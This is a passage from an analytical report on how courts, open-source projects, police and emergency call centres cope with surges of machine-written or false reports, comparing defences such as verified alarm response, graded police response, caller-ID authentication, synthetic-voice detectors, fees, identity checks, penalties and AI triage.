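Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders are gloomier in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*. They argue that many institutions relied, without planning to, on the fact that writing takes effort. Now that it doesn't, institutions use AI to sort or detect what other people's AI has written. They call this a "no-win" arms race and say the defending AI "will never achieve supremacy". Their opening example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that closed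 to submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. It has since reopened with its own method of detecting them, but nobody knows how long that method will work.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Schneier and Sanders are mainly talking about telling machine text from human text, and the Australian officials' failure to identify a bot request supports their view. Friction doesn't depend on telling the two apart, because a fee is the same whoever wrote the request. Backlogs in the German courts rose by about 4%, which supports the view that the strain is moderate, at least through 2025.

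Schmitz and colleagues predict that friction will usually be enough, but their own paper gives much of the reason to doubt this. They note that the puzzles websites use to screen out bots no longer do so reliably, and that friction may not deter hostile senders or make requests shorter. Of the 84 cases they collected, 76 involve longer or more complex requests. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, but Weiss's program got around that kind of barrier in 2019 by switching addresses. The collection also doesn't measure whether any government's response worked. The prediction therefore rests mostly on earlier surges, in which people still had to write their own text or copy someone else's.

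The curl team doesn't fit either account well. It had little need to detect AI, because most of the reports were accurate. Dropping the bounty gave it only about a month of relief, and the strain was severe enough that Stenberg's wife raised concerns about his working hours. A government can slowly hire more staff, but curl depends on a handful of maintainers and the companies that pay for support.

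Both sides agree that cheaper writing help benefits most of the people who use it. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich have always been able to pay someone to put their case well. In the courts of the German state of Saxony, the authorities conceded 1,403 claims before any ruling in 2025 and settled another 576, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Some claimants who would once have given up after a refusal can now get as far as a concession or settlement.

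Some of the new claims will be weak. Claimants in Saxony won 21.2% of the cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024 and 26.3% in 2022. The decline began before the surge in claims, and many of the cases decided in 2025 must have begun before it too, so the lower success rate may not be a sign that AI is encouraging weaker claims.

NRV proposes offering claimants a simple online route into the social courts, with help in using it. If the online form collected only the facts a judge needs, claimants would keep most of the benefit of easier writing and judges would have much less to read.

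## Trials of defences: what reduced false responses and at what cost

The curl maintainers can settle a doubtful report by running the code. Police in some cities do something roughly similar for burglar alarms by having someone look at the building before officers set off. Checking alarms this way is the best-measured defence against untrue reports, although nearly all the untrue reports were mistakes rather than lies and most of the measurements predate generative AI.

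### Burglar alarms

When an alarm goes off, a monitoring company usually phones the building and calls the police if nobody answers with the right code. Officers find no crime on 94% to 99% of the resulting visits, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Each visit usually takes two officers 20 minutes.

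Salt Lake City first tried fines. Police answered an owner's first four false alarms for free and the city billed $100 for each later one, but Governing reports that this didn't reduce false alarms enough. On December 1, 2000, the city switched to "verified response", under which police go to a burglar alarm only after someone has found signs of a break-in. Alarm companies began sending private guards, usually for $35 a visit. If a guard finds a broken door, police give the call top priority. They used to give all burglar alarms low priority. Police still go straight to panic, robbery and duress alarms.

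Blackstone and colleagues give these figures, with response times running from dispatch to arrival.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Responses that proved valid | Burglaries in the city | Response time, most urgent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 2,169 | 12 min 4 s |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 2,209 | 11 min 12 s |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 2,512 | 5 min 32 s |
| 2008 | 619 | 7 | 2,022 | 4 min 39 s |
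| 2015 | 307 | 3 | 2,018 | 5 min 53 s |

Alarm responses in Salt Lake City fell by 90% in a year and stayed low. Blackstone and colleagues estimated the policy's effect by comparing the city with a weighted average of cities that had kept the old system. They put the reduction at 8,253 responses a year, or 87% of the total for 2000. The weighted average tracked the city poorly before 2000, and the researchers don't claim to have shown causation. But the new rule forbade most of these responses, so there is little doubt about why they fell.

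Results elsewhere seem to have depended on enforcement. False alarms fell by 97% in two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, where police rarely fine anyone and may answer unverified alarms when they aren't busy. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, puts the typical reduction at around 90%, but only three of the eight cities in the Blackstone data came close to that.

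The evidence on burglary is weaker. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that verified response cut burglaries by 26%, but Salt Lake City averaged about 2,070 a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4% fewer than in 2000. Most of the 26% therefore comes from their estimate that burglaries would otherwise have risen by about a fifth. Three cities (Evansville, Stockton and Orlando) make up 92% of the comparison, so a local rise in burglary there would make verified response look successful. *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a column in the industry outlet SecurityInfoWatch, complained that crime was no lower after five years. The raw burglary counts support this, with the Salt Lake City Police Department recording 2,359 in 2006. The safer conclusion is that burglars didn't take lasting advantage of the change.

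Alarm visits fell sharply in 2001, but responses to urgent calls got only 52 seconds faster that year, and the large improvement came in 2002. If fewer alarm visits sped up responses by relieving an overloaded queue, the improvement should have come sooner. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department took time to adapt, and they also mention highway rebuilding that may have eased traffic. In its own summary, the police department claims a gain of "nearly one minute". FOX 13 reported an average of 11 minutes 58 seconds for the year to September 2022. If that time is measured from the call, it is close to the 12 minutes 54 seconds that Blackstone and colleagues give for 2008, but if it is measured from the dispatch, the gain has disappeared.

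The policy probably brought help sooner to real burglaries. Police used to take 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm, while guards typically take 6 to 15. But Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the policy left the average alarm owner about $103 a year worse off and people without alarms about $9 better off. The policy also needs enough alarm customers nearby to keep guards in business, so it suits cities better than rural areas.

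Valid responses also fell, from 64 to five in one year, and the counts don't show why. Police may have logged the burglaries that guards discovered as ordinary burglary calls instead of valid alarm responses. If they didn't, verification screened out true alarms about as thoroughly as false ones, perhaps because guards left when they saw no damage.

Seattle adopted a similar rule on October 1, 2024 (Bosch, 2024, *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns*). Officers now need audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness before they respond, and a motion sensor alone is not enough, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* attributes the rule to depleted police resources. The city had received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls a year, and police confirmed a crime in fewer than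 4% of those in 2023, according to The Post Millennial. An alarm company told reporters that Dallas and San Jose had tried and rejected the policy.

Better synthetic content would do little to fool a guard who checks the building in person. Fabricated video could fool someone checking remotely, but footage from a camera fixed to the wall is harder to fake than a clip sent by a stranger.

### Where verification stops

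Salt Lake City is best known for requiring proof before police answer an alarm, but it has never required verification when someone might be in danger. Panic and hold-up alarms generally make up only about 10% of alarm responses, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department, but they accounted for most of the visits that remained after 2000. Officers made 8,297 alarm visits from 2001 to 2015, of which 91 proved valid, or about one in 91. That is a very low rate for burglary alarms, but it is well above the one-in-a-thousand chance that justifies answering a reported shooting in the earlier example.

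Riedman argues that police should "stop responding to obvious hoaxes", because a large response is what the hoaxer wants. Riedman considers a single caller the clearest sign of a hoax. By contrast, the 2023 attack at a Nashville school brought dozens of calls in its first minute, and more than 2,000 people called about the shooting at Michigan State University the same year. Riedman puts the chance that a lone call about a school shooting is a hoax at 99.999999%.

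Dispatch officials hold that call-takers must not discount a threat to life. The Public Safety Threat Alliance describes a "no-fail" duty to treat each report as valid until there is definitive proof of a hoax. In Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk*, Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, which supplies emergency-call systems, defends the old rule "when in doubt, send them out".

Riedman's percentage can't be right as a measurement, since it implies one real attack for every 100 million lone calls, and US schools received about 850 hoaxes in a year. But the argument behind it gets stronger with each minute that no one else calls. When the first call arrives, a real attack and a hoax both have one caller. Using the earlier guess of five real attacks a year alongside those 850 hoaxes, the chance that the report is true is about one in 170, so police should go. If only one real attack in ten would still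 have a single caller after two minutes, the chance would then be about one in 1,700, which is below the threshold, but the first officers would already be on their way.

This reasoning fits a full school on a weekday but not a house at night, where a real shooting may have only one witness. Hoaxers target homes most often.

Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides both favour a graded response and disagree mainly about how many officers should follow the first ones. Riedman would still send the first officers while a supervisor phones the school, and would let either the supervisor or the first officer on the scene cancel the rest, as fire departments do every day. DeMar would send responders but tell them about the call-taker's doubts so they approach more carefully.

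Suppose a full response to a school brings 40 officers for 45 minutes and a graded one brings four. The graded response saves 27 officer-hours on each hoax. With 170 hoaxes for each real attack, it saves about 4,600 officer-hours per real attack, but the other 36 officers set off a few minutes later when the attack is real. A department that thinks this delay could lead to several deaths will keep sending everyone. Neither Riedman nor DeMar offers a measurement that would settle the question.

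Counting the officer-hours saved also leaves out the risk that officers shoot someone, as they did in Wichita. A graded response should reduce that risk, since fewer armed officers arrive and they know the call may be false. This seems to me the most promising change for homes, where waiting for a second caller doesn't help.

### The FBI's warning signs

Call-takers need some basis for doubting a call, whatever the size of the response. The FBI lists warning signs and advises people to read them together and in context. Synthetic content could hide some of these signs, and nearly all of them have innocent explanations.

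| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Would better synthetic content hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet phone number, often blocked or all zeros or nines | Many people use internet calling | No |
| Call to a non-emergency line | A frightened person rings a number they know | No |
| No other callers | The attack has just begun, or has one witness | Possibly, if one person could run several convincing callers |
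| Call from outside the country | A relative abroad is reporting for someone | No |
| Vague or changing details | Shock, or a poor view of events | Partly; a fluent story still needs local knowledge |
| Mispronounced local names | The caller is a visitor or speaks another first language | Yes |
| Calm or scripted delivery | Shock, or a speech app | Yes |

The FBI gives no figures for how often genuine callers show these signs, so nobody can work out from the list how much each one should lower a call-taker's confidence that a call is real. Adding the signs up is also risky. A person in shock may be both calm and vague, so the two signs together are weaker evidence of a hoax than they seem.

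Synthetic content can also add false evidence. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers background audio of gunfire and screaming "far more dangerous" than an artificial voice. A reader of Riedman's article similarly objected that call-takers in recent Tennessee hoaxes could hear what resembled live gunfire, and that police will respond to that however few people call. Realistic sound makes the call-taker more certain before a second call could be expected. Checking the building still works as a defence because fake audio doesn't change what is happening there.

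### Checking through another channel

Of these checks, phoning the supposed scene takes the fewest resources. The call-taker has to use a number already on file, because calling back the reported number may reach the hoaxer. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that centres agree on contacts with schools and businesses in advance.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the alarm industry, where companies now phone the owner's mobile and other numbers before calling police. SecurityInfoWatch says some cities have cut false alarms by up to 70% with these calls and other measures, including registration, higher fines and better alarm panels. That figure is a maximum from an interested party, and it concerns owners who make mistakes and are glad to admit them. In an emergency, the person who answers may be wrong about what is happening at the far end of the campus, or, in a house,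 may be the gunman. Riedman says to assume the worst if nobody picks up, because an unanswered call proves nothing.

Caller-ID authentication makes it harder to display a victim's number falsely, which survey respondents named most often as a barrier to checking. In 2018, Connecticut Public reported that designers of the next emergency network, which they expected to cost more than $10 billion, were working on a trustworthy alternative to caller ID. Since 2021, US regulators have required large phone companies to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, confirming the caller's right to use the number. Better synthetic voices don't affect the signature, but it identifies only the number, not the person calling. A caller with a real throwaway number doesn't need to fake one, and the Purgatory group reportedly used Google Voice numbers in its university hoaxes.

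A shared record of incidents could catch hoax calls that a signature misses. In February 2026, someone using an internet phone number told police they had shot their wife. The address they gave belonged to a gaming company employee who had been swatted before, and a department in another state received a similar call from the same number. Either fact would have given a dispatcher who saw it good reason to warn the officers. But the survey found that many centres have no central body that tracks their incidents.

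Records of swatting help only if they reach responders in time. NPR (2022) describes how officers rushed into Chillicothe High School in Ohio, some with rifles drawn, after a report of 24 injured students. After finding nothing, one officer asked the others whether they had seen that day's email about swatting. Databases also fill slowly when reporting is voluntary. The Week's *A 'swatting' epidemic* (2024) counted more than 550 attempts reported since the FBI began national tracking the previous May, well below the 2023–24 total for schools alone. AI would weaken matching that relies on repeated scripts more than matching by address, because the hoaxer has to tell police where to go.

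### Detectors of synthetic media

The best telephone detector in the earlier comparison wrongly flags about 5% of real callers and misses about 5% of synthetic ones. Suppose an emergency centre takes 1,000 calls a day and receives one synthetic hoax a month. If it ran the detector on every call, it would flag about 1,500 real callers a month to catch that one hoax.

The detector is more useful if the centre applies it only to calls that would send armed officers. If one of 20 such calls in a month is a hoax, the detector will flag it and about one real caller. Such a flag is enough to justify phoning the scene and warning the officers.

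A centre would also have to keep retesting its detector, because each new generation of voice software wears it down.

### Identity checks, fees and limits

Where nobody's life is in danger, institutions can make submissions harder to send. Schmitz and colleagues studied 84 cases of surging demand and found that governments had added friction of this kind in 14. Its main advantage is speed, because an office with a payment system can raise a fee almost at once, whereas redesigning a service can take years.

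Fees deter poorer people more, whether or not their claims are true, and many jurisdictions forbid charging for welfare applications. Even among people who can pay, the evidence is mixed. Cities can easily collect fines from alarm owners, whose names and addresses are known, and Governing describes charges that reach $4,000 for a business's 20th false alarm. Yet Blackstone and colleagues say that well over 90% of alarm calls remain false despite fines and similar measures. The curl project removed a reward instead of adding a fee, and ending its bug bounty gave it relief for about a month.

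Identity checks do more against a flood because they stop one sender from getting around a per-person limit by opening 50 accounts. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services, and more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it, though the quality varies widely. These checks can shut out people who have no documents or are afraid to give their names. Texas may have silenced relatives and neighbours in this way when it stopped taking anonymous reports of child abuse. Better synthetic content will weaken checks based on a voice, a face on a screen or a picture of a document, but it will have much less effect on checks that use a cryptographic key a government issued in person.

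Limits on numbers have a theoretical case in Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts and peer review. Naito defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions times the time each takes. If that load grows by a fraction g each year, and the institution starts with s times the capacity it needs and adds none, it becomes overloaded after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

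Hiring raises s, but the time left before an institution is full grows only with the logarithm of s. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff adds 2.6 years, whether the institution is nearly full or half empty. Slowing that growth multiplies the time left. Naito concludes that institutions should slow the growth in load, and that hiring alone only delays overload.

Under the formula, modest limits help less when an office has little time left. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% multiplies the remaining time by about 1.9, so an office with ten years left gains nearly nine years, but an office with one year left gains less than 11 months. Doubling staff helps more than this cut when an office has less than about three years left. Many of the services that now want limits are already strained, so they probably need both limits and more staff.

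A limit that stops growth works better than either measure, but it makes some submissions wait. Naito proposes a queue tied to the sender's identity, and accepts that it raises problems of privacy, due process and timely access. In a simulation with assumed figures, the whole scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, but this advantage disappeared in most runs if the effect faded within about six years. Nobody has tried the scheme in a real institution. A queue is also useless when the delay itself causes the harm, as with an intimate image or a reported shooting.

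### Penalties

Penalties do little harm to honest reporters, as long as the law punishes only people who knew the report was false. A cautious witness may still hesitate to call, so the wording of public warnings matters.

Hoaxers are hard to catch. Riedman explains that a hoaxer can open a free internet phone account with an anonymous email address and hide its origin behind a private network. Investigators then need a second piece of information to trace the call. A ransom demand provides one because the money has to go somewhere, so threats like the $10,000 bomb demand of March 2026 should be easier to solve than calls meant only to cause panic. If the sender is abroad, police also need another government's help.

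Prices give a rough idea of how sellers see the risk. According to The Week, one Telegram group advertised "extreme harassment" for $100 a day, a low price that suggests the sellers did not expect to go to prison. Alan Filion did go to prison, but his four-year sentence for more than 375 calls amounts to about four days per call.

Arrests may still help by stopping prolific callers. A lull in school hoaxes after earlier arrests suggests this, though other things changed in the same period. Synthetic voices weaken this defence by removing one way to identify the caller, but payment records and online boasting can still expose a hoaxer.

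### Responses that an institution can undo

An institution that can't tell true reports from false ones can still limit the damage from acting on a false one. It can narrow its response, as South Korean banks do when they release everything in a frozen account except the disputed deposit, and it can hear objections quickly. Neither step requires detecting fakes, so more convincing synthetic content doesn't directly weaken these protections.

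Appeals need staff, and a person who can generate a false report can also generate a false objection. If a bank receives 100 objections a day and can decide 80, it will start missing a five-day deadline within weeks. It must then choose between keeping innocent people's accounts frozen and releasing money to thieves. Appeals can also harm people who made true reports, because sometimes the thief or abuser wins. I still expect appeals to be the best defence for banks and platforms, but the Korean rules date from May 2026 and no results have been published.

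Police have less room to reverse a response once it has begun. They can cancel the second wave of cars or stop a search early, but they can't undo a shot, so they need to take precautions before officers reach the door.

### AI triage

Institutions have also used AI to sort incoming submissions. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, nearly always for a single step of the process. In Brazil, for instance, the authorities adopted tools to detect AI-generated medical certificates in applications for disability benefits.

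Seattle's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, whose software listens to emergency calls, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026). Danish research had found that the software recognised cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers did, but with more false positives. That is a good trade-off because sending an unneeded ambulance does far less harm than missing a cardiac arrest.

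In New Orleans, AI handles only repeat calls about car crashes. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, a statement from OPCD, the agency that runs the city's 911 centre, explains that a crash usually brings many calls and that the tool starts only after someone has reported the crash and responders know about it. Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist* adds that the tool takes calls only from within 200 metres of the crash, and only when dispatchers are busy. It therefore has to recognise when a caller on the same block has a different emergency. Neither account gives an error rate.

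Unlike the Seattle system, AI used to dismiss suspected hoaxes would leave people without help when it made mistakes. US emergency centres take hundreds of millions of calls a year, so software that wrongly dismissed one in 100,000 would turn away more than a thousand callers. DeMar says public safety leaders don't want AI to judge a call's legitimacy on its own, and would use it to point out anomalies and suggest questions. In that role it could still help with a flood of calls, since every duplicate crash call it handles frees a call-taker. Hoaxers with better synthetic content could mislead it as easily as they could mislead a person, and perhaps more consistently, because every copy of the software makes the same mistake.

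### The defences compared

| Defence | Type of evidence | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified response to burglar alarms | Counts before and after in eight cities; comparison with other cities for one | False alarms down 7% to 97%; effect on burglary uncertain | About $103 a year for the average alarm owner; unsuitable for threats to life |
| Waiting for other callers | Call counts from a few real attacks | None for hoaxes avoided | Delay in a real attack; little use for homes |
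| Phoning a known contact | Claims from the alarm industry | Up to 70% fewer false alarms, together with other measures | Misleading if the contact is unaware or under threat |
| FBI warning signs | Expert judgement | None | Doubt about callers who are in shock, foreign or disabled |
| Graded response | Argument, and practice in fire services | None | Later reinforcements in a real attack |
| Shared incident records | Survey and individual cases | None | Staff time; warnings that arrive too late |
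| Caller-ID authentication | Technical reasoning | None for hoax calls | Upgrading networks; no help with throwaway numbers |
| Synthetic-voice detectors | Laboratory tests | About 5% errors each way for the best telephone result | False suspicion of real callers |
| Fees | City records and one software project | Too little for alarms in Salt Lake City; about a month's relief for curl after ending payments | Exclusion of poorer people |
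| Identity checks and limits per person | Theory and government practice | None for false reports | Exclusion of frightened or undocumented people |
| Penalties | Case histories | Fewer school hoaxes after arrests, cause uncertain | Investigators' time; little reach abroad |
| Partial action and fast appeal | Legal rules, too new to judge | None | Some wrongful releases; staff for appeals |
| AI triage | Medical research and limited use by emergency centres | Faster recognition of cardiac arrest, with more false positives | Missed emergencies if staff let it dismiss calls |
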